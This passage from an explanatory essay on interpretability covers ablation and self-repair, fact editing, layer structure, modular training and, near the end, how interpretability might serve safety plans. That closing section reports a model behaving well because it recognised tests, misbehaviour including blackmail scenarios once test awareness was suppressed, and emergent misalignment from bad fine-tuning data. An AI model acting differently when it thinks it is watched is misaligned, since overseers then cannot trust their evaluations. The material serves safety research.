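| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models made up for the whole loss and slightly increased the lead. The three larger ones lost more than half of what the removed heads had contributed. Someone who removed these heads from the smallest model and looked only at its answers would conclude that the heads did not matter.

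The larger models still contain protective responses, since holding the responding heads fixed made the loss worse in all six. In the largest model, 34 heads accounted for most of the helpful response, compared with a single head in the 1-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses may partly cancel in larger models, but have not tested this.

It is too early to conclude that single ablations become reliable in large models, because the evidence comes from one task with fixed templates and the largest model here is small by current standards. McGrath and colleagues also saw 70% recovery in a 7-billion-parameter model, though they removed whole layers and tested factual recall. Gong and colleagues looked for backups in eight other models, in circuits that continue repeated text. The heads their method selected restored more of the behaviour than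 random heads did in all eight models, but beat the next most obvious candidates in only five.

### Why would a network compensate?

Compensation is puzzling because a model in normal use never loses a part. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which switches off random units during training. But Chinchilla also compensates and was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent might occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would favor robustness in the same way. They call this a conjecture, and nobody seems to have observed such breakage during training.

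Rushing and Nanda prefer an explanation they call iterative inference. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer refines. Several heads can do a given job, and the first to do it also signals that it is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. Two observations support this explanation: the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text when no head has been removed, and they start copying names in the indirect-object task if they receive the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. However, Rushing and Nanda note informally that some heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have substitutes.

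Gupta and colleagues offer a related explanation, that suppression may exist to correct an overshoot. Partway through the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead rises above its final value, and later layers reduce it. The two largest models do not overshoot. If the explanation is right, smaller models need more suppression and so have more to release. Overshoot and suppression broadly developed together during training, but this does not establish that one caused the other.

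*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) tracks the Hydra effect as it emerges in toy models during training and links it to hierarchical structure in the data. If that is right, changing the structure of the data should change how much a network compensates for removed parts.

Of these explanations, only dropout and accidental breakage require training to prepare a network for damage. If someone switches off one of two radiators in a room with a thermostat, the other will run for longer, even though the thermostat wasn't installed to compensate for a failed radiator. Parts can therefore have stable functions in a network that repairs itself. For example, a head that always suppresses the leading answer will suppress it less when its lead shrinks, but the head still has the same function. However, we can't assume that the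 remaining parts will keep producing the same outputs after one is removed.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Researchers can also reverse an ablation by damaging the input and restoring one part at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) called this method causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer favoured "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one place at a time and checked whether the answer came back. Restoring MLP layers in the middle of the network had a strong effect at the last token of the subject. They concluded that these layers help store such facts, and they changed facts by editing the weights of one of the layers.

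*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing is mostly not a useful guide to where to edit a model. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little, and the tracing results for a particular fact were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit.

The two results are compatible because tracing identifies places where restoring the original information is enough to recover the answer, while editing requires a place where new information can override the old. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, many layers may be able to supply a new answer that later layers will use. A successful edit at one layer therefore does not show that the layer determined the original answer.

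Wang and Veitch (2025) found in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that well-optimized edits in randomly chosen places could work as well as edits in the places that localization had identified. This weakens the argument that a successful intervention shows what a part does. Guo and colleagues (2024) reported results more favourable to localization in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. When they limited changes to the components that look up a fact, the changes held up better under different question formats and were harder to undo by retraining. Localization may therefore help with editing if the method targets a specific mechanism and the test of success is demanding enough.

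### Which experiments fix which problem

Removing one part at a time can miss a part that has a substitute. Researchers can remove several parts together instead, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Gong and colleagues start with a set of known parts and measure the effect of removing each remaining head, both with that set intact and with it removed. Removing a backup head has a much larger effect once the known set is gone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backup heads in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The score fell to about 0.40 when they instead first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depends on which parts are removed. The method can't find a redundant group unless researchers already know one of its members.

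Combining removal with restoration, as in causal tracing, can show whether two parts are redundant or both necessary. If either part is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one has no effect, but restoring one after damaging both brings the behaviour back. If both are necessary, removing one has a large effect, and restoring only one after damaging both has none.

The observed loss mixes a part's own contribution with the response of other parts. Path-specific ablation addresses this by removing the part's influence along some routes and leaving the others intact, or by holding later parts at their original outputs. Gupta and colleagues removed the influence of the name-retrieving heads on selected backup heads alone, and the backups hardly responded. The backups therefore seem to react to changes elsewhere in the network, not directly to the missing output. Holding everything else fixed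 shows what a part contributes in the intact model, but predicting how well the model would do without the part requires letting the others respond.

A part may be essential because it supplies normal conditions, such as a constant that later layers expect. The transistors whose removal stopped every game illustrate this problem, and neither joint nor path-specific ablation solves it. Replacing the part's activation with one from a closely matched text keeps the constant and changes only the information that differs between the texts. Checking the effects on unrelated tasks also helps.

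Adversarial ablation searches for the most damaging combination of removals. Bushnaq and colleagues use it for weight components. It can catch substitutes and opposing effects that single or random removals miss. A long search can also exploit harmless interference, so a failure is most informative when a few removals are enough to cause it. Researchers can then examine those parts one by one.

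## Are layers processing stages?

When McGrath and colleagues removed a whole layer from a language model, the remaining layers often made up for much of the loss. This would be surprising if layers were processing stages, each finishing a job that the next depends on. In that case, layers would be the obvious parts, and researchers could give a complex localization by assigning one operation to each.

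Alternatively, the residual stream may work more like a shared document that every layer can read and revise. One operation could then take several layers, and several unrelated operations could take place in the same layer.

Researchers studying this question usually count an attention layer and the MLP layer after it as one layer, so GPT-2 small has 12 layers instead of 24.

### Two layers, four paths

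Let x be the vector that enters the first layer, and let F₁ and F₂ be what the first two layers compute. The residual stream after each layer is then

h₁ = x + F₁(x)

h₂ = h₁ + F₂(h₁)

If the layers were linear, applying F₂ to a sum would give the same result as applying it to each term and adding up, so

h₂ = x + F₁(x) + F₂(x) + F₂(F₁(x))

Each term corresponds to one path: around both layers, through only the first, through only the second, or through both. Each further layer doubles the number of paths, because every existing path can go through it or around it, so a network with L layers has 2ᴸ paths. With 12 layers there are 4,096, and about 85% of them pass through four to eight layers. Only one passes through all 12, and it would be the only path in a network without residual connections.

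Deleting a layer from a residual network removes half of the paths through it, and swapping two adjacent layers changes only the quarter that pass through both. But real layers are not linear, so some outputs depend on several paths together. Some paths also matter much more than others. Counting paths therefore explains how a residual network could still work without a layer, but can't predict whether a particular network will.

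*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which researchers deleted and reordered the layers of residual networks. Veit and colleagues (2016) concluded from such experiments that these networks behave like ensembles of many shallower networks that jointly determine the output.

### Evidence for stages

Some evidence for stages comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. Tenney and colleagues (2019) probed the language model BERT. According to the summary of this work in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), the layers acted like a classical language-processing pipeline, which works out parts of speech first, then grammar, and then meaning.

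A probe shows where information is readable, which may not be where the model computes or uses it. What one layer writes to the residual stream stays readable until another layer overwrites it. Averages can also mislead. If a model resolved half of all pronouns at layer 4 and half at layer 12, the average would be layer 8, even though it resolved none there.

Researchers can also check what a model would predict if it stopped early. The logit lens takes the residual stream after a middle layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally turns the final vector into token scores. Lad and colleagues combined this with other measurements of models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, and proposed four stages:

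1. **Detokenization:** early layers combine tokens that belong to the same word or name. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest here.
2. **Feature engineering:** the next layers build up features of the text. Probes become more accurate, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction.
3. **Prediction ensembling:** from about halfway, more neurons raise the scores of particular tokens. These neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the network.
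4. **Residual sharpening:** in the last layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them.

Lad and colleagues say the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, stages can overlap, and particular kinds of token may be processed differently. The logit lens is also unreliable in early layers, because it relies on a direction meaning the same thing at every depth. Part of the contrast between the second and third stages could therefore come from the method. Even if the stages are real, the middle two each cover many layers, so identifying them does not show what any one layer does.

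### Deleting and reordering layers

Lad and colleagues also deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining. They measured how often the most likely next token stayed the same. Except for changes at the ends of the network, the altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. Swapping did less damage than deleting, as expected from the number of paths each change affects.

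Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models. Lad and colleagues think the first layer is an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. The middle layers also matter, since changing up to 28% of predictions is a large effect for one layer.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024), the changes were more drastic. Most of the experiments used a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Sun and colleagues altered a growing block of middle layers, again without retraining, and tested the model on science questions, common sense, word prediction and maths problems. From least to most harmful on average, the changes were:

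1. running the layers in parallel on the same input, averaging the results, and feeding the average back in, for three rounds
2. running the layers in a random order
3. running them in reverse order
4. running them in parallel once
5. skipping them
6. replacing all of them with copies of the middle one

With the first five changes, performance declined gradually as the block grew. With the last, it quickly fell to chance.

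Reversing the middle layers does not ruin the output, as reversing an assembly line would ruin the product, so they are not stages in that sense. They are not interchangeable either, because replacing them with copies of one layer does harm. Sun and colleagues compare them to painters who pass a canvas along a line. Each painter adds something different, but all of them can work on a canvas at almost any point in its progress.

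Order matters more for some tasks and models than for others. Performance on the maths problems fell the most under nearly every change. When Sun and colleagues ran layers in parallel, the model set up the right calculations for a shopping bill but calculated 3 × 16.50 as 50.50 instead of 49.50. A Pythia model of similar size was less robust to reordering than Llama 2.

Nepal and colleagues removed each layer in turn from Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found single layers that seemed crucial for maths. Removing layer 23 from the Qwen model, or layer 15 or 18 from the Llama model, cut accuracy on maths problems by 60 to 80%. On trivia questions, the largest drops were only 10 to 30%. The same layers remained critical after three kinds of further training, and the Qwen model still produced fluent text without layer 23.

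This is good evidence that some layers matter much more than others for maths, but it does not show that the reasoning takes place there. A step-by-step solution has more places for an error to occur and spread than a short trivia answer. If removing a layer lowered the chance of getting each of ten steps right from 99% to 90%, the share of correct solutions would fall from 90% to 35%. Testing the same layers on long tasks that involve no maths would help to show whether they matter for mathematical reasoning in particular or for any task with many steps.

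### Do models use their depth?

Depth should allow a network to build on its own intermediate results. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether it does, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer and measured the relative change in what each later layer added to the residual stream:

‖dₗ − dₗ′‖ / ‖dₗ‖

Here dₗ is what layer l normally adds, and dₗ′ is what it adds after the skip. Doing this for every pair of layers gives a matrix of the effects of one layer on another, much like Simon's.

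When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the first half of the model, what later layers computed changed considerably. Skipping a layer in the second half had much less effect on later layers, although second-half layers were about as important for the prediction. When they skipped second-half layers only while the model processed earlier tokens, later tokens were barely affected, except by a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half mostly makes separate adjustments to the prediction of the next token.

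By this measure, the second half is closer to being nearly decomposable than the first. But layers that interact weakly do not necessarily perform distinct operations. If forty layers all slightly adjust the same prediction, one may be able to study each separately and still find little that distinguishes them.

Csordás and colleagues also expected models to use deeper layers for harder problems, but found no sign of this across five difficulty levels of maths problems or in questions that required more steps. In another experiment, they trained linear maps to predict the activations of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters from those of one with 1.5 billion. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They infer that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps. If so, a feature that one layer builds in a small model may take several layers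 to build in a large one, which cross-layer transcoders allow for.

These results are suggestive but not conclusive. The main measurements used ten maths problems, and the comparison of difficulty levels used twenty problems per level. A linear map shows that two layers hold similar information, but they may have computed it differently. A harder problem may also need a longer written solution without making any single token harder to predict. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths did use more depth for later steps, so the architecture allows this.

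### A shared workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of a model building on intermediate results. The Anthropic researchers asked the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 to complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". They could read the intermediate result 21 from the activations about 71% of the way through the network and the next result, 42, at about 79%. The answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. Replacing activations at different depths confirmed this order.

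This conflicts with the conclusion that the second half only refines predictions. The models and methods differ, which may explain some of the disagreement. The prompt also required an immediate answer, so the model had to carry out its intermediate steps across layers instead of writing them down.

To read these results, Gurnee and colleagues used what they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they computed a matrix J that describes how a small change in the residual stream at that layer affects the final vector, for the current token and later ones, on average over 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the logit lens gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The ordinary logit lens skips the multiplication by J.

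The lens results divided Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three bands. The lens showed little in roughly the first third of the layers, abstract concepts that persisted over many tokens from about 38% to 92% of the depth, and mostly the next token in the last layers. The first boundary could exist only because the lens works badly in early layers, but a change also appeared at that depth in an experiment that didn't use the lens. When the model was given mixtures of two countries' names, the activations in early layers changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the depth onwards, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply between the two. Broad stages may therefore exist even though single layers are not stages.

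Gurnee and colleagues compare the middle band to a global workspace, but take no position on whether the model has experiences. In global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, a small shared store makes information available to many specialized processes. About 25 of the lens's directions were active at a time, and these never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but changing them could redirect the model's reasoning. For example, the model answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but it answered 6 when the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant".

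The same replacement could also affect several operations. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 swaps of this type, which also covered months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the expected answer, and 101 did when the swap was applied at double strength. Several mechanisms can therefore use the same representation, but the swaps failed often enough that the lens, which has directions only for concepts with single-token names, probably captures only part of it.

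Such a workspace is a hub, like the residual stream as a whole or the consumption sector in Simon's economy, but it is much narrower than the residual stream. A narrow hub would be easier to reconcile with near-decomposability, because if the other parts influenced each other mainly through a few dozen active directions, those directions would be the sort of summary quantities that Simon's second proposition requires.

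One experiment fits this idea. On 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate concept, Gurnee and colleagues swapped only the part of the concept's representation that lay outside the workspace. The answer changed to match the new concept 28% of the time. This fell to 6% when they also held the workspace's directions for the concept at their original values, so most of the effect had passed through the workspace.

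But other information bypasses the workspace. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace, the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue it. Removing the most active workspace directions left the model able to classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, although the heaviest removal reduced its accuracy on multi-step questions to near zero. Much of the network can therefore work without the workspace, but Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the rest consists of clearly separate modules.

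### Locating operations across layers

When computation crosses layers, researchers cannot simply assign one job to each layer. Localization is still possible, because a part does not have to occupy one continuous region. For example, the indirect-object circuit has steps that happen in order, but its heads are spread across several layers, alongside heads that do other things.

Han and colleagues found largely separate sets of neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning. These sets were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, with some language neurons in early layers too. Removing a whole layer would therefore affect together functions that researchers can separate by selecting neurons across layers.

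Researchers can also look for mechanisms that span layers by testing which layers depend directly on each other. Csordás and colleagues subtracted a layer's contribution from the input of one later layer at a time, without letting the change spread to other layers. When they looked only at effects on later tokens, a few pairs of layers stood out, and the two layers in a pair were not always close together. This suggests that some mechanisms that span layers are sparse enough to trace.

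Localization becomes less useful as a part spreads across more layers. If an operation consists of small adjustments by components in forty layers, locating it may mean listing much of the network. Localization would fail if computation were typically so spread across layers that the smallest set of components able to reproduce a behaviour usually included most of the model. Researchers could check this by finding such sets for many behaviours chosen in advance and comparing their sizes in shallow and deep models trained on the same data.

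## Networks trained to be decomposable, and what this costs

Ordinary training rewards a language model only for good predictions, so it separates the model's operations only where separation improves predictions. The entanglement described so far could therefore come from the training method rather than the tasks. Researchers can test this by changing the training or the architecture to favour separate parts and measuring how much the model's performance drops.

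### Experts that compete

An early attempt was the what-and-where experiment of Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991), in which separate small networks divided two tasks between them. Jacobs and Jordan repeated it with an improved design in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*. Each input showed one of nine objects in one of nine places, and a label specified whether to identify the object or the place. Three "expert" networks each gave an answer yᵢ. A gating network, which received only the label, assigned the experts weights gᵢ that summed to one, and the system's answer was g₁y₁ + g₂y₂ + g₃y₃.

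The experts specialized because they competed for training examples. On each example, expert i received this share of the learning signal:

hᵢ = gᵢ exp(−eᵢ/2σᵢ²) / Σⱼ gⱼ exp(−eⱼ/2σⱼ²)

Here eᵢ is the squared error of expert i's answer and σᵢ is a scaling constant. Suppose two experts have equal gating weights, σ is 1 for both, and their squared errors are 1 and 3. The first expert gets 73% of the signal and the second gets 27%. Training also moves the gating weights towards these shares, so the first expert's lead on that task tends to grow.

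The three experts had 36, 18 and no hidden units. Locating an object is simple enough for a network without hidden units, and the expert without them always learned that task, while one of the larger experts learned to identify objects. Competition can therefore match tasks to suitable experts. But the researchers had supplied both the boundaries between the experts and a label for the task, and ordinary text has no such label.

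### Sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, and they gradually lowered the number kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

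They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of nodes that still performed well when all other nodes were fixed at their average activations. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance.

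The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both types of opening mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

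A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 that one bracket gives among 10. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and Gao and colleagues found that it does. This is better evidence for their account than the circuit's small size, because they probably could not have predicted this error from a wrong account.

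The three circuits studied in detail were chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day of work. Some nodes in the quotation-mark circuit also had other meanings in ordinary code. In circuits for harder tasks, a concept was often spread across several nodes that also had other functions.

### One pool of experts per document

Many large language models replace each MLP layer with a mixture of experts, which consists of many smaller MLPs and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found little sign that the experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model specialize by subject matter. When they grouped tokens by which experts the router favoured, the groups were mostly grammatical or lexical, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

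Their own model, EMO, uses the fact that a document tends to stay on one subject. During training, it chooses experts as follows:

1. The router computes a probability for each expert at each token, and averages these over the whole document.
2. The d experts with the highest averages form the document's pool.
3. Each token can use only experts from the pool. If the router gives three experts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last two are in the pool, their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4.

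d varies randomly between documents so that the trained model works with pools of many sizes. Developers of such models add a training penalty to spread the work evenly over the experts. If this penalty were computed over just a few documents, it would push each document's tokens towards different experts and undo the effect of the pool, so Wang, Bhagia and Min computed it over many documents at once.

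EMO has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, of which eight are active for each token. For each subject in a set of exam-style benchmarks, the researchers kept only the most relevant experts. With a quarter of the experts, EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for an ordinary model trained on the same data. With an eighth, EMO's accuracy fell by about 3 points and the ordinary model's by about 15. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, the complete ordinary model scored 42.4%, so a drop of 15 points would leave it close to chance. A more sophisticated method of choosing experts did not prevent the ordinary model's decline.

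These results show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, but other subjects might need the same experts. Removing the experts for one subject and checking whether performance on the others drops could test this. Another experiment suggests that the groups are not fully independent. When a group of 32 experts was trained further on its own and put back into the full model, the full model improved but did not do as well as the group had done alone.

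### Choosing the location in advance

EMO lets training determine which experts handle a subject. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues instead choose which part of the network learns it. They multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. Where the mask is zero, the example cannot change the weights, but the network still computes its output as usual.

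In one experiment, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed the images. The researchers let images of 0 to 4 train only one half of this code, and images of 5 to 9 only the other. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9 well, but produced nearly the same image for every 0 to 4. Training on separate digits does not automatically produce such a clean split, because a code learned from only five of the digits normally contains enough information to reconstruct the other five.

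The method can also affect more than the labelled examples. When Cloud and colleagues routed the updates for the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream, that coordinate also became associated with "Oregon" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption. Their explanation is that once one part of the network has learned something about a topic, it reduces the errors on related text, which leaves less for the other parts to learn.

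But neurons chosen for one topic can also be used for others. In a model with 700 million parameters, 20 words related to virology were routed to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and 1.94 on general text. After brief retraining on general text and then on two virology texts, the increases were 0.18 on virology texts and 0.03 on general text. The neurons therefore held some knowledge specific to virology, but the network had also been using them for general text.

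Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduce this dependence by also changing how the network computes its output during training. They reserve one attention head and 64 neurons in each layer for a topic:

| Training text | Parts in use | Weights that change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as on the topic | All | Reserved weights |
| Labelled as off the topic | All except the reserved part | All other weights |
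| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row forces the rest of the network to work without the reserved part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several topics, with a core MLP and one smaller module per topic in each layer.

These methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead modify existing mixture-of-experts models to make dangerous knowledge removable. They copy the experts that the router selects more often for texts on the dangerous topic than for general text, then continue training so that only the copies learn from the texts on the dangerous topic. In a 35-billion-parameter model, removing the copies lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions by 48.4 points, while MMLU scores changed by less than 3 points.

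### The argument for localised hardware

Seet and colleagues think that superposition calls for a more basic change, to the hardware as well as the model. They start from simpler models such as generalized additive models, which compute

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

When a model's inputs do not interact, anyone can read off each input's contribution. Such models remain competitive on small tables of data but do badly when the answer depends on combinations of many inputs. Seet and colleagues argue that densely connected networks suit today's chips, which move information quickly and efficiently. Hardware that moved less information would lead designers to use local interactions, and each node could compute a more complicated function to compensate. The researchers expect such systems to compete with ordinary networks only on smaller datasets.

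Complicated nodes may be no easier to explain than complicated connections. Seet and colleagues propose penalizing interactions between many inputs, which might help. Restricting communication between modules also does not guarantee that they specialize. Béna and Goodman's two-module networks specialized sharply only when almost no connections between the modules remained.

The closest method that Seet and colleagues cite is Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which penalizes connections between neurons according to their distance. Liu and colleagues reported that it made networks more modular with little loss of accuracy, though only on small tasks. The neurons are assigned positions only to compute the penalty, so the hardware remains as densely connected as before.

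### The price of finer parts

The costs of these methods vary enormously:

| Method | Imposed or resulting part | Reported cost | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse weights | Circuits of a few nodes | 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for the same capability | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| EMO | Groups of experts for a subject | Between 1.9 points worse and 0.4 points better on five sets of benchmarks | 14 billion parameters |
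| Reserved weights | One head and 64 neurons per layer | 5 to 6% more compute | 254 million parameters |

Dividing a network by subject seems to reduce its efficiency only a little, while making individual connections readable reduces it greatly. But some of the inefficiency of sparse weights comes from wasted neurons and from software that does not exploit the zeros, so the total is a poor measure of how useful entanglement is. Gao and colleagues expect both problems to lessen, though they doubt that such models will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

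The methods also produce different kinds of parts. A module reserved for biology can be named in advance, but its name describes the texts that trained it, not an operation it performs. EMO's groups also correspond to subjects, such as health and US politics, rather than operations. Two groups may each learn the same operation separately, as happened in the networks that learned addition twice. Training with sparse weights comes closest to producing parts whose operations can be named, such as detecting a quotation mark. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found individual weights far easier to interpret in sparse models than in dense ones, although most of the nonzero weights they tested had no single short description.

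Shilov and colleagues give the clearest measurement of leakage between parts. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish. They assigned the reserved weights to Spanish and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The other weights learned as much from these 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, so about 0.7% of the information leaked. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But these models are tiny, and two languages are probably easier to separate than two sciences.

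In a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the reserved weights held knowledge of biology. After the researchers deleted these weights, the model needed 350 steps of further training to recover that knowledge. A model trained without any articles labelled as biology, medicine, chemistry or environment also needed 350 steps, while a model whose knowledge of biology had only been suppressed after training needed 50. This suggests that little knowledge of biology remained in the rest of the first model.

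Separation is less complete in the other cases. The router in EMO distinguishes subjects only weakly in early layers, and every document uses the same attention layers and one shared expert. Jin and colleagues say some hazardous knowledge stays in the original experts and in weights their training never updates. They add a conventional unlearning step to remove it, so relocation may not account for the whole effect. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network.

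### From modular networks to ordinary ones

If a modular network performs as well as an ordinary one, the task does not require entanglement. EMO comes close to showing this for broad subjects. But its comparison is also evidence that ordinary models lack the same modules, since an ordinary model with the same architecture and training data scored similarly but had no usable groups of experts. Dense models also needed much larger circuits than equally capable sparse ones.

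These comparisons concern experts and individual nodes. A dense model might still contain compact circuits made of directions or weight components, especially if, as Elhage and colleagues suggest, it approximates a larger and sparser network. Studying a weight-sparse model could then reveal what the dense one computes. Some evidence supports this, since dense models of similar capability also misclassify long nested lists as flat.

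Gao and colleagues looked for a more direct link by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. They added "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer, and trained the sparse model so that a computation could switch between the models and still give the dense model's predictions. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change to the representation of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

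The bridges show that the two models have related representations, but the models could still compute them by different steps. One could test this by using the sparse circuits to predict the dense model's mistakes on tasks chosen in advance. If a sparse model trained without bridges predicted the mistakes equally well, the circuits might reflect the structure of the tasks more than the workings of the dense model.

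## What safety plans need from decomposability

Much research on the parts of language models aims to make AI systems safer. The plans for doing so need very different things from a network:

| Plan | What has to be true of the network |
| --- | --- |
| Read one variable, such as whether the model takes a conversation for a test | The activations reveal the variable, including on new kinds of text |
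| Steer or edit one trait | Changing the trait leaves other behaviour mostly as it was |
| Remove one capability | Researchers can find everything the capability depends on, and other abilities need little of it |
| Audit a model for hidden aims | A hidden aim leaves traces that investigators can find and interpret |
| Certify that nothing dangerous is present | The known parts account for everything, and researchers can work out their combined effects |

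The table orders the plans roughly by how much near-decomposability they need, from least to most. Audits are hard to place. A single trace can be enough to expose a model's aim, which requires less near-decomposability than removing a capability does. But developers also want to release models when auditors find nothing, and relying on that result is close to certifying the model.

### Reading one variable

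A linear probe for deception scores an answer by a weighted sum of a layer's activations. The probe does not require the network to have a separate part for deception, because it can combine evidence spread across all the neurons in the layer.

A probe trained to detect deception may instead detect other properties that tend to occur with it. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image network that detects dog heads. In the layer before its dog-head detector, the network has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on that earlier layer can combine these into an accurate "dog detector", although the layer may have no such feature. A deception probe might similarly combine signs of secrecy, role-play and conflict, and it would work as long as these usually accompany deception. The more a network mixes deception with unrelated properties, the more likely the probe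 is to fail on unfamiliar texts.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team recalls predicting that probes built from a few sparse autoencoder latents would do better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. This prediction seems to have been mostly wrong. The result is disappointing for sparse autoencoders, but it suggests that developers can build useful probes without first finding the network's parts.

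### Steering one trait

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. According to the DeepMind team, this was because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

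If that direction also carried something else, such as general caution, misbehaviour could have risen for a reason unrelated to tests. The DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. They also mention that several steering vectors stopped the model from saying it was being tested but did not lead it to blackmail anyone in the test scenarios. The model's statements about being tested and its behaviour during tests may therefore depend on partly different directions.

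Researchers have more evidence about emergent misalignment, in which a model that developers fine-tune (train further) on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o:

1. They measured how active each of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder latents was before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.
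2. They took the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased the most and steered the original model with each.
3. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment without making the model incoherent.

The most effective latent seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original model malicious, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar latents in four openly available models. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misaligned answers.

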